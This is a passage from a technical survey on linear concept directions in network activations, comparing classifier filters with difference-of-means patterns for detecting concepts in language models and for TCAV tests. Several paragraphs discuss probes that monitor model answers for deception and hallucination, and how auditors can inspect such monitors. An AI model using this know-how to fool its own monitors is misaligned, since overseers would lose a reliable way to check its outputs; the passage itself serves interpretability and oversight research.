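Standardising each coordinate, which means dividing it by its standard deviation, turns the pattern from a map of covariances with the label into a map of correlations. In the 64-channel simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the correlation map matched the true signal pattern with a correlation of only 0.87, compared with at least 0.96 for the covariance map. The signal was almost absent from the correlation map in the corner where the distractor was also strong, because the distractor inflated the standard deviations there.

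There is also a case for using correlations instead of covariances. Haufe and colleagues describe recordings in which a weak brain signal follows the label closely and a huge artefact follows it slightly. The covariance may then peak at the artefact, while the correlation is higher for the brain signal. A correlation map reduces the problem without removing it, because the artefact is still slightly correlated with the label.

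For a trained network, raw activations are usually the sensible units because the later layers receive them. Standardising is still useful while fitting a penalised classifier, because the penalty on large weights otherwise affects coordinates with small values most. Converting back to raw units means dividing each filter weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and multiplying each pattern entry by it. A pattern from standardised activations needs this conversion before it is added to raw ones.

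### Too few examples for an inverse

Subtracting the two class means from $n$ examples leaves at most $n-2$ independent deviations. Sadeghi and Becker estimated the covariance for sentiment from 1,000 reviews, so their estimate could show variation in at most 998 directions. LLaMA's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the estimated variance was zero in at least 3,098 directions. Computing the filter would require dividing by zero in those directions, because it divides by the variance in each one.

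The estimated covariance can be inverted once there are enough examples, but the inverse is inaccurate until there are many more. For Gaussian data with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, errors in the estimated covariance multiply the filter's separation by about $\sqrt{1-d/n}$. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the filter loses 29% of its separation. Keeping 95% of it takes about ten times as many examples as dimensions, or 42,000 for activations of this size.

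This gives a rough rule for when ignoring the covariance makes a better detector. In the two-channel example from the first section, the pattern had 64% of the ideal filter's separation. If the ratio is the same in 4,096 dimensions and we ignore errors in the means, an unpenalised filter outperforms the pattern (the difference of means) only when $\sqrt{1-d/n}$ exceeds 0.64, which takes about 7,000 examples. With fewer examples, the pattern is the better detector even though the covariance holds useful information.

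### A family of directions between filter and pattern

Few people have to make that all-or-nothing choice, because a single parameter can move gradually from one direction to the other. Sadeghi and Becker use the family

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\Delta ,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the estimated within-class covariance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. Along a principal axis of the noise with variance $e$, the formula divides the difference of means by $e+\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is small, directions with little variance get a large weight, as in the filter. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every variance, the divisor is nearly the same everywhere, and the result points along the difference of means.

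Adding $\lambda$ has the same effect as shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler matrix. Let $\tau = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)/d$ be the average variance per dimension. Then

$$\Sigma_W+\lambda I \;\propto\; (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_W+\alpha\,\tau I, \qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

The simpler matrix, $\tau I$, has the same total variance, spread equally over all directions. At $\lambda=\tau$, the two matrices have equal weight. Sadeghi and Becker identify this as the linear form of regularized discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 1989.

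In the two-channel example, $\tau$ is 0.585 and the weights are proportional to $(1,\ 0.30/(0.15+\lambda))$:

| λ | Weights | Angle from the pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (filter) | (1, 2) | 63° | 99.0% |
| 0.1τ | (1, 1.44) | 55° | 98.6% |
| τ | (1, 0.41) | 22° | 95.3% |
| 10τ | (1, 0.05) | 3° | 93.4% |
| very large (pattern) | (1, 0) | 0° | 93.1% |

Accuracy falls steadily here because the covariance is known exactly. When the covariance is estimated, an intermediate $\lambda$ usually gives the best detector. Sadeghi and Becker found the best value near $\lambda=\tau$ in their main experiments.

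Expressing $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$ is important because the average variance per dimension differs greatly between models. It was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A raw $\lambda$ of 1 would therefore be about a hundred times $\tau$ in LLaMA, where it would give something close to the difference of means, but would be a negligible correction in Gemma.

The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to try a range of values and compare their AUROC on held-out examples. This takes little compute, because one decomposition of the centred data can be reused for every $w_\lambda$. Formulas such as Ledoit and Wolf's give the amount of shrinkage directly, but they are designed to minimize the error in the estimated covariance matrix, which doesn't guarantee the best detector.

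### What a very small λ gives

With a singular covariance, the small-$\lambda$ end of the family isn't the filter. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span all the within-class deviations in the sample. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, Sadeghi and Becker show that the direction approaches

$$(I-VV^\top)\,\hat\Delta ,$$

which is the part of the difference of means that lies outside those deviations. Along this direction, every training example with the concept has exactly the same score, and so does every one without it. The training data look perfectly separated with no spread at all, whatever the true quality of the direction.

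More examples can make this direction worse. In the example with 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, the direction estimated from 50 examples per class has an AUROC of 0.999 on new data, about the same as the difference of means. With 2,001 per class, the deviations fill 4,000 dimensions, and the direction must lie in the remaining 96, which contain only a small part of the true pattern. Its AUROC drops to about 0.80, while the difference of means from the same examples is nearly perfect. If a detector gets worse as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions, too little shrinkage is a likely cause.

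Unlabelled activations can provide extra data for estimating the covariance. Haufe and colleagues suggest taking a pattern from one dataset and multiplying it by the inverse covariance of another to get a filter for the second. This may beat a filter from the original data if the signal is the same in both datasets and the noise differs. It works only if the pattern is accurate, because the overall covariance also includes the gap between the classes. With equally common classes in the 4,096-dimensional example, the variance along the true pattern is 17 instead of 1. The inverse therefore divides the correct part of a noisy pattern by 17 and leaves most of the error unchanged. For the pattern from 50 examples per class, this would cut the AUROC from 0.999 to 0.58, even with a perfectly known covariance. Unlabelled data in which the concept is rare are safer.

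### Converting a penalised filter

Converting a classifier with a penalty on its weights doesn't generally return the difference of means, as the first section noted. For ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights, the result has a simple formula. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance of all the data and $c=\pi(1-\pi)\Delta$ the covariance of each coordinate with the label, where $\pi$ is the share of examples with the concept. The ridge weights are $(\Sigma_x+\lambda I)^{-1}c$, which point the same way as $w_\lambda$ for the same $\lambda$. Multiplying them by the data covariance gives

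$$\Sigma_x(\Sigma_x+\lambda I)^{-1}c .$$

Along a principal axis of the data with variance $e$, this is the label covariance multiplied by $e/(e+\lambda)$. Components with variance much larger than $\lambda$ therefore barely change, while those with variance much smaller than $\lambda$ shrink nearly to zero.

If the data have variances of 1 and 100 along two principal axes, and the label covaries equally with both, the difference of means lies at 45° to both axes. With $\lambda=10$, the conversion multiplies the first component by 0.09 and the second by 0.91, so the converted pattern is 39° away from the difference of means and lies almost entirely along the high-variance axis. In the two-channel example, the same bias is at most 5° because the concept accounts for most of the variance.

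The converted vector is still the correct pattern for the detector's score, but that score partly follows strong distractors that the penalised detector failed to cancel. Haufe and colleagues likewise note that noise left in the output of any imperfect detector makes noise-related channels appear in its pattern. They recommend checking the detector's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

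An auditor of a deployed monitor may want to convert its filter into a pattern. If a deception monitor's converted pattern mostly follows text length, the auditor has learned something about the monitor that a clean difference of means for deception would not show. Conversion is also the only option for someone who has a classifier's weights but no labelled examples, since the data covariance can be estimated without labels.

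An audit should use activations that the detector was not trained on. For the perfectly separating direction described above, the training scores are rescaled labels, so conversion on the training set returns the difference of means however badly the detector performs on new data. Conversion on new activations shows how they vary with the detector's score.

### Choosing the penalty for interpretability as well as accuracy

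One could choose a filter's penalty so that the filter itself resembles the true direction, instead of converting the filter afterwards. To make this resemblance a measurable criterion, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, define a detector's interpretability as the average cosine between its weight vector and the true solution over many training sets. In practice, they draw these training sets by resampling the available data.

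Interpretability is the product of reproducibility and representativeness. Reproducibility is the average cosine between the individual weight vectors and their mean direction, and representativeness is the cosine between that mean direction and the true one. If each weight vector is scaled to length 1 before averaging, the length of the average is the reproducibility. The projection of the average onto the true direction is the interpretability, which equals that length times the representativeness. A detector can therefore fail because its weights vary between estimates or because they are consistently wrong.

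Kia and colleagues first applied the measure to the two-channel example, using Lasso, a regression whose penalty drives many weights to exactly zero. The most accurate setting had a performance (one minus the expected prediction error) of 0.988 and an interpretability of 0.45. The strongest penalties removed channel 2, which raised interpretability to 1 but lowered performance to 0.929.

They conclude that regularisation can make weights interpretable if its strength is chosen by the right criterion, which qualifies the claim by Haufe and colleagues that it cannot. Their example favours Lasso, though, because the true pattern has a single nonzero entry and Lasso tends to produce sparse vectors. Haufe and colleagues point out that a sparse filter can extract a signal present in many channels, and that a filter with many nonzero weights can extract one present in a single channel. There is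 no general reason to expect concepts in a network's activations to line up with individual coordinates.

For real recordings, the true solution is unknown, so Kia and colleagues use the difference of class means in its place. They tested this substitute on simulated recordings with a known solution. The resulting estimates of interpretability were consistently too high, but they rose and fell with the correct values and led to the same choice of penalty. One likely reason for the overestimate is that the detectors and the difference of means were computed from the same examples and shared some errors.

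They then took magnetic brain recordings from 16 people who looked at faces and scrambled faces, with 76,500 features per trial. For each person, they chose the Lasso penalty once by performance alone and once by the plain average of performance and estimated interpretability, excluding any setting with a performance below 0.6. The averages across people were:

| Measure | Chosen by performance | Chosen by both |
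|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Reproducibility | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Representativeness | 0.45 | 0.74 |

Interpretability doubled, while performance fell by 0.04. For two of the 16 people, both criteria selected the same detector. In the simulations, two penalties gave detectors with statistically indistinguishable performance but clearly different interpretability, so choosing by performance alone can amount to picking almost at random among directions that detect equally well.

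The reproducibility figures overstate how stable the estimates are, because the resampled training sets overlap. For the difference of means with 50 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, resampling would give a reproducibility of about 0.77, compared with 0.53 for fresh samples.

The gain in interpretability also follows partly from how interpretability is defined. The measure uses the difference of means as the truth, so a filter counts as interpretable to the extent that it resembles a pattern. The measure therefore cannot show that patterns explain better than filters, and it would count a confound in the class means as part of the truth. Someone who only wants the pattern could use the difference of means directly. The criterion is more useful when one vector has to serve for both detection and explanation. On the same recordings, the difference of means reached a performance of only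 0.58 as a detector, compared with 0.79 for the compromise.

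## Detecting a concept: the accuracy a pattern gives up

Some uses of a concept direction need only its scores. A monitor that flags deceptive answers, for example, doesn't have to show how the network represents deception. A filter is the natural choice for such a detector, and using a pattern instead can reduce accuracy. In published comparisons, this loss ranges from nothing to most of the detector's value. The pattern can be more accurate than the filter when new inputs differ from the contrast set.

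### Why no other score beats the filter

As noted earlier, no score of any kind ranks examples better than the filter's if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an activation is with the concept and without it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio catches the largest possible share of examples with the concept at any given rate of false alarms, so its AUROC is also the highest possible. For class means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the logarithm of the ratio is

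$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu_+)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_+)+\tfrac12(x-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_-)=\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Big(x-\frac{\mu_++\mu_-}{2}\Big).$$

The terms quadratic in $x$ cancel because both classes have the same $\Sigma$. This leaves the filter's score minus a constant, so the filter ranks examples in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Logistic regression assumes log-odds of this linear form, and Sadeghi and Becker note that for such classes its direction approaches the filter's as the amount of data goes to infinity.

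If the covariances differ, a quadratic term remains and a nonlinear detector can do better than a linear one. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested for this advantage in detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. They used three models and three datasets of prepared answers labelled factual or hallucinated. In all nine combinations, a small neural network came within 0.002 AUROC of penalised logistic regression, which is linear. Statistical tests rejected Gaussian distributions in every case, so a linear detector can perform about as well as a nonlinear one even when the theorem's assumptions fail.

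### Predicting the loss from the covariance

Dividing the pattern's separation by the filter's gives the share that the pattern keeps:

$$\frac{d'(\Delta)}{d'(\Sigma^{-1}\Delta)}=\frac{\Delta^\top\Delta}{\sqrt{(\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta)(\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\big(\sum_i p_i e_i\big)\big(\sum_i p_i/e_i\big)}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the within-class variance along principal axis $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of the squared length of $\Delta$ that lies along that axis. The share kept is 1 if every axis that $\Delta$ touches has the same variance, and it falls as those variances become more unequal. The table gives the result for a filter with a separation of 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.983:

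| Squared length of Δ by axis | Separation kept | AUROC of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All on axes of equal variance | 100% | 0.983 |
| Half at variance 1, half at variance 4 | 80% | 0.955 |
| Half at variance 1, half at variance 100 | 20% | 0.663 |
| 99% at variance 1, 1% at variance 1,000 | 30% | 0.740 |

The even splits are the worst cases for their range of variances. If the largest variance is $k$ times the smallest, the Kantorovich inequality guarantees that the pattern keeps at least $2\sqrt{k}/(1+k)$ of the filter's separation. This bound is weak when $k$ is large, so the position of $\Delta$ matters more than the range of variances.

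In the last row, the noisy axis holds so little of $\Delta$ that it tilts the pattern by only 6°, yet it reduces the pattern's separation by 70%. The filter almost ignores that axis. The cosine between the two directions is still 0.995, so a high cosine doesn't show that a filter and a pattern detect equally well.

The term $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta$ is easy to estimate because it is the within-class variance of the pattern's scores. But the formula also contains the inverse covariance, so it overstates how well a filter could detect the concept if the estimated variance along some axis is too small. A safer check is to fit a regularised filter, measure the AUROC of both the filter and the pattern on held-out examples, and convert each to a separation with $d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$.

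### Measured losses

In the three language models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the best regularised filters for truthfulness and sentiment had held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The losses were largest in Gemma, where the difference of means scored 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, against 0.968 and 0.978 for the filters. Under the Gaussian formula, it kept only about 13% and 17% of the filters' separation. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Gemma's difference of means has a large component that doesn't help to detect the concept, much like the noisy axis in the table.

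The choice of layer mattered less. The measurement was repeated at ten depths, and from three-eighths of the way through each network onward, the best direction's AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any one model and concept.

Lee and colleagues found a smaller but consistent loss. Averaged over the nine combinations, the results were:

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
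| Linear discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.952 |

Some of their tables label the first row "Fisher", which usually means the discriminant with the inverse covariance. In every combination, the pattern's AUROC was 0.088 to 0.156 lower than logistic regression's, and the pattern kept 49% to 65% of the separation. The shrunken discriminant differs from the difference of means only in using the covariance, and it closed 73% of the average gap, so most of the filter's advantage came from accounting for variation within the classes.

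Using the covariance this way requires shrinkage. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting the logistic regression, AUROC fell to 0.790, below that of the plain difference of means. Rescaling magnifies low-variance directions, where the estimates are least reliable.

In the paper's most striking result, AUROC fell to 0.499, about chance, after the researchers removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations. This supports simple linear detectors, but it doesn't show that the pattern is a good one, because the same drop would happen with almost any concept. Once that direction is gone, the class means coincide, so any linear score has the same average for both classes. In Haufe's two-channel example, removing the pattern leaves only channel 2, which is useless alone but valuable to a filter.

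Lee and colleagues also standardised each coordinate before computing the difference of means. Scoring with that vector is the same as scoring raw activations with weights $\Delta_i/s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the coordinate's standard deviation. This is partway to a filter, since it accounts for unequal variances and ignores only the correlations. It may be one reason why their patterns never did as badly as Gemma's, although the models and tasks also differed. The correction is worth trying whenever a difference of means has to be used as a detector, because it needs only one variance per coordinate. It works best when the noisiest variation is confined to a few coordinates.

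### False alarms when the concept is rare

A small difference in AUROC can greatly change how many false alarms a monitor raises. In the two-channel example, the filter's AUROC is 0.9995 and the pattern's is 0.982. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs contain the concept and the operator wants to catch 95 of them. The filter then raises about 14 false alarms, and the pattern raises about 920. False alarms therefore make up about 13% of the inputs the filter flags and about 91% of those the pattern flags.

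The threshold should also depend on how common the concept is. For Gaussian scores, the midpoint between the class means minimizes errors only when both classes are equally common. The threshold should be higher for a rarer concept, and AUROC doesn't help in choosing it.

### Cases in which the choice hardly matters

The largest direct comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), found no overall loss of accuracy. It tested detectors for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.942 and a trained linear detector 0.940, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual features from sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without concept labels, scored only 0.695. The ranking changed little when the researchers added negative examples until only about 1% of texts contained the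 concept.

The average combines results that differ by layer. In the larger model, the pattern scored 0.955 to the trained detector's 0.933 at the earlier layer, but the detector scored higher at the later one, 0.942 to 0.921.

Several features of the benchmark make a tie more likely. It had only 144 training texts per concept, which is little data for learning how thousands of coordinates vary together. Each token also received the label of its whole text, so in a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, even the word "the" counted as an example of the bridge. Much of the task also depends on vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The result is good evidence that a difference of means can identify what a text is about from few examples, but weaker evidence for concepts such as truthfulness, where true and false answers can use nearly the same words.

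How a detector combines token scores can matter as much as its direction. AxBench defines the detection task using the highest token score in a text. When Sadeghi and Becker applied that rule to filters fitted at the last token, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. They didn't refit the filters on all tokens, so the drop reflects using the filters differently from how they were fitted, rather than a general weakness of the rule.

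Sample size affects the choice even within one task. With up to 200 examples, Lee and colleagues got better results from a classifier restricted to three directions, the first being the difference of means. Logistic regression on all coordinates did better with 500 or more.

Sometimes the two directions are nearly the same. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared logistic-regression weights with differences of means for two traits, averaging the cosine over layers:

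| Trait | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

They attribute the exception to greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen. When classes overlap, the classifier turns its boundary to reduce errors, which moves the weights away from the difference of means. They suggest logistic regression may be better in such cases.

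The fitting procedure may also explain the high cosines. When both classes have the same number of examples, the first step of logistic regression from zero weights points exactly along the difference of means. A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the weights close to that direction. Each trait had only 50 training scenarios, so the cosines may be high because the classifier could learn little about the covariance, even if the best possible filter is not close to the pattern.

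Herbster and colleagues also had reason to prefer logistic regression because its intercept gave them a threshold for deciding which tokens to steer. A pattern can have a threshold too, such as the midpoint between the two classes' average scores.

### When the distractors change

A filter can cancel a distractor only if the distractor behaves as it did in the contrast set. In the heartbeat example, if the second sensor's polarity later flips, the filter's subtraction doubles the heartbeat instead of removing it.

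Haufe's two-channel example shows how much this can cost. The table keeps the class means and the variance of each channel fixed and changes only the correlation between the channels' noise. The middle column is the regularised filter with $\lambda=\tau$, whose weights are (1, 0.41):

| Noise correlation in new data | Filter (1, 2) | Regularised filter | Pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.77, as in training | 99.0% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
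| −0.38, half as strong | 93.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| 0 | 88.1% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| +0.77, reversed | 81.4% | 90.7% | 93.1% |

In the last row, the variance of the filter's score is $1.02+4(0.15)+4(0.30)=2.82$, compared with 0.42 in training. The gap between the class means is still 3, so d′ drops from 4.63 to 1.79 and accuracy is $\Phi(1.79/2)$, or 81.4%. The pattern gives channel 2 no weight, so the change doesn't affect it.

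The filter has already lost its whole advantage when the correlation is half as strong, and this holds for any single suppressor. Let $c$ be the training covariance between the noise in the two channels, $c'$ the covariance in new data, and $s^2$ the suppressor's variance, which stays the same. The filter gives the suppressor a weight of $-c/s^2$. Compared with the pattern, this changes the variance of the score by

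$$\frac{c^2-2cc'}{s^2}.$$

The change is negative, and therefore helpful, only if $c'$ has the same sign as $c$ and is more than half as large. A user who expects a distractor to weaken by more than half should prefer the pattern.

Regularisation partly protects a filter against changed conditions, but it loses some accuracy when conditions stay the same. If examples from the new conditions are available, estimating the covariance from both settings works better. In the example, averaging the original and reversed covariances makes the correlation zero, and the resulting filter is the pattern itself. A filter estimated from varied examples cancels only the distractors that behave consistently across them.

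These results assume that the class means differ in the same way in new data. If the new difference of means is $\Delta'$, a detector $v$ has a gap of $v\cdot\Delta'$, so a pattern fails when $\Delta'$ is nearly perpendicular to the old difference. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.12 between the hallucination patterns of different datasets, compared with 0.85 between the patterns of two halves of one dataset, split by question category. In a small pilot with one Qwen model, they took the pattern from prepared answers and applied it to answers the model had generated itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance.

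Trained filters can also transfer badly, as the logistic-regression detector of evaluation questions did after learning to recognise templates. When Lee and colleagues adapted logistic regression from one hallucination dataset to another with 500 labelled examples, its AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for detectors trained and tested on the same dataset. Neither transfer test has a reported comparison of a filter and a pattern, so these results can't settle which is more robust.

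AxBench allows a direct comparison under a milder shift. Its test set included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense, and its training set had none. The filter and the pattern still tied on average. The two-channel example shows that a pattern can be much more robust than a filter, but this depends on which part of the data changes.

### Concept bottleneck models

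A post-hoc concept bottleneck model turns a trained network's activations into a short list of concept scores and fits a new classifier to those scores. A model for classifying birds might score each picture for a hooked beak and striped wings, then predict the species from the scores. Pahde and colleagues, who favour patterns for most purposes, recommend filters for these models. They argue that the final classifier can work with vectors that diverge from the true concept directions, but needs scores that accurately show whether each concept is present. They didn't test this, but a short calculation supports their argument.

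Let the activation be $x=Ay+\varepsilon$, where $y$ lists the concept labels, the columns of $A$ are the directions in which the concepts move the activation, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma_\varepsilon$. Up to terms that don't involve $y$, the log-likelihood is

$$y^\top A^\top\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}x-\tfrac12\,y^\top A^\top\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}A\,y .$$

The posterior over the concepts depends on the activation $x$ only through $A^\top\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}x$, a list of filter scores, one per concept, so these scores keep all the information the activation contains about the concepts. Pattern scores, $A^\top x$, generally lose some of it. The final classifier can separate concepts that are mixed in the scores, but it can cancel a distractor only if another score also contains it.

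If the two-channel example is used as a bottleneck with one concept, the pattern score contains only channel 1, so no later linear classifier can exceed 93.1% accuracy. The filter score allows 99.0%. If the bottleneck also has a second concept whose pattern lies along channel 2, but the class still depends only on the first concept, the two pattern scores together contain both channels. The final classifier can then reach 99.0% with weights of 1 and 2. But someone reading those weights would conclude that the second concept matters twice as much as the first, although the class doesn't depend on it at all. With filter scores, the best classifier gives the second concept a weight of zero.

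In this example, the filters make the bottleneck both more accurate and easier to interpret. But the final weights are also a filter, applied to the concept scores, and like any filter they can mislead when a score is inaccurate or a concept is missing from the list. Multiplying these weights by the covariance of the scores shows how each score varies with the prediction. With a few dozen concepts, this covariance is much easier to estimate than the covariance of the original activations.

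## Testing whether a model relies on a concept

A network can represent a concept without using it, so an accurate filter or pattern doesn't show whether the concept affects the network's decisions. Testing that also requires the readout, the part of the network that computes the output from the activations at the chosen layer. For example, an auditor may want to know whether an image classifier's score for "doctor" depends on the person in the photograph being a woman. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that heat maps of important pixels don't show this kind of dependence, because they don't relate the output to an abstract concept.

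In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to check whether a model relies on a concept. The auditor defines the concept with a set of examples and can choose it after the network is trained.

Let $f$ be the readout and $\nabla f(x)$ its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of the activation $x$ increases. For a concept direction $h$, the sensitivity is

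$$S(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot h .$$

This is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along $h$. The TCAV score is the share of examples for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\#\{x : S(x)>0\}}{n}$$

In Pahde and colleagues' version, all $n$ examples contain the concept. A score near 1 means moving along $h$ raises the output for nearly every example, and a score near 0 means it lowers the output for nearly every example. Because the score counts only signs, tiny effects can produce a high score. Users generally read 0.5 as little or no influence, but it can also come from strong effects that raise the output for half of the examples and lower it for the other half.

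Most users of TCAV take $h$ from the weights of a linear classifier, so they run the test with a filter.

### Why the test needs a pattern

Suppose that adding a little of the concept $c$ to an input moves the activation at a rate $v = dx/dc$. The chain rule then gives the concept's effect on the output:

$$\frac{df}{dc}=\nabla f(x)\cdot v$$

The sensitivity measures the concept's effect only if $h$ points in the direction that the concept moves activations. A pattern estimates this direction if the contrast set has no confounds. Moving along a filter generally changes distractors as well as the concept, and the readout may respond to the distractors.

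The two-channel example from the first section, in which the concept moves activations by (3, 0), shows how far apart the answers can be. The table compares four linear readouts, for which the gradient is simply the list of weights:

| Readout weights | Change in output when the concept appears | Sensitivity with the pattern (1, 0) | Sensitivity with the filter (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
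| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The filter gives the highest sensitivity for the readout that does not depend on the concept, and zero for the readout that the concept affects most. For the readout (1, −1), the filter's sensitivity has the wrong sign. The pattern's sensitivities are always proportional to the true change.

### A toy model with a known answer

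Pahde and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a two-dimensional toy model. A linear readout with weights (1, −1) separates class A from class B, and some examples of class A contain a concept that shifts them along (1, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, so the concept has no effect on the output. They then added a distractor, rotated it through 180°, and fitted a pattern and a filter at each angle. The pattern gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, while the filter's sensitivity varied with the distractor's angle, even though that angle doesn't affect whether the readout uses the concept.

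Their appendix derives the filter for a rotated distractor, but it contains a sign error. Put the first axis along the concept. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and let the distractor have variance 1 along $r=(p,\,-q)$, where $p=\sin\tau$ and $q=\cos\tau$. The within-class covariance is then

$$\Sigma=\sigma^2 I+rr^\top=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma^2+p^2 & -pq\\ -pq & \sigma^2+q^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

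The appendix has $+pq$ off the diagonal, which doesn't match its own definition of $r$. With the correct sign, the filter is

$$w\;\propto\;\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}\sigma^2+q^2\\ pq\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can check this by letting $\sigma^2$ shrink to zero. The filter then approaches the direction $(q,\,p)$, which is perpendicular to $r$ and cancels the distractor completely. With the appendix's sign, the filter generally would not cancel it completely. The sign error changes which way the filter leans but not the size of the angle, so the paper's conclusion stands.

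The next table uses this formula with $\sigma^2=0.25$ and a readout whose weights lie along the second axis, so the correct sensitivity is always zero. It gives the sensitivity as a fraction of the largest value that any direction of the same length could have:

| Distractor angle τ | Angle of the filter from the concept | Sensitivity with the filter | TCAV score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
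| 30° | 23° | 0.40 | 1 |
| 45° | 34° | 0.55 | 1 |
| 60° | 41° | 0.65 | 1 |
| 120° | −41° | −0.65 | 0 |
| 150° | −23° | −0.40 | 0 |

At 60°, the test suggests that the concept raises the output for every example, but at 120° it suggests that the concept lowers the output for every example, even though the concept and the readout are the same.

The scores are all 0 or 1 because a linear readout has the same gradient everywhere, so the sensitivity is the same for every example. A pattern estimated from a finite sample is never exactly perpendicular to the readout, so its sensitivity is slightly positive for all examples or slightly negative for all of them, and its TCAV score is also 1 or 0. Pahde and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the sensitivity itself and treating zero as equivalent to a score of 0.5. Anyone who runs TCAV on a nearly linear readout should also check the size of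 the sensitivity and whether its sign stays the same when the direction is estimated from other examples.

### How much alignment with the "true" direction proves

In a real network nobody knows in advance which direction is correct, so Pahde and colleagues created concepts that they could add or remove. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. In FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, they replaced one body part with a random alternative. For each image $i$, the "true" direction is

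$$h_i=x_i^{+}-x_i^{-},$$

the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. The alignment of a candidate direction is its average cosine with these differences. As the first section reported, patterns had the higher alignment at every convolutional layer of VGG16. The same trend appeared in two other image networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

Much of this advantage follows from the choice of measure. Write $\hat h$ for a candidate direction of length 1. Its alignment is

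$$\frac1n\sum_i \hat h\cdot\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}=\hat h\cdot\left(\frac1n\sum_i\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\right),$$

which is largest when $\hat h$ points along the vector in brackets. That vector is the average of the paired differences, each scaled to length 1. If the concept moves every activation by a similar distance, it has nearly the same direction as the difference of means for the paired images, which is a pattern. A filter can match the best possible alignment only by pointing the same way as this pattern-like average.

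The measure is still reasonable for TCAV, because the test needs the direction in which inserting the concept moves activations. But using the same result as evidence that patterns give better explanations in general would be circular, because it assumes that a good explanation is a difference between activations.

Pahde and colleagues also looked at which neurons have the largest entries in each vector. For the timestamp concept, the pattern's top neurons respond to timestamps, while the filter's include neurons that respond to other features. This comparison doesn't use the paired differences. But a filter needs entries for distractors to cancel them, so one would expect even a filter that works perfectly to include unrelated neurons.

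### Scores on a dataset that forces the network to use a concept

The FunnyBirds experiment provides better evidence because its correct answer comes from the design of the dataset, not from a difference between activations. Pahde and colleagues generated 5,000 training and 1,000 test images of ten classes of birds. Each class has one defining part, either a yellow beak of a particular shape or a wing of a particular shape and colour. The other parts vary at random, so a network can recognise the class only from its defining part.

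The researchers computed a TCAV score for each class and its defining part, using activations from the last convolutional layer. They then took the distance from 0.5, which ranges from 0 to a best possible value of 0.5, and averaged it over the classes:

| Network | Pattern | Filters (four kinds of linear classifier) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
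| ResNet18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For VGG16, maps of sensitivity at each image position show how a filter fails. In one example with a wing concept, negative sensitivity elsewhere in the image outweighs the correct positive sensitivity around the wing, so the total has the wrong sign.

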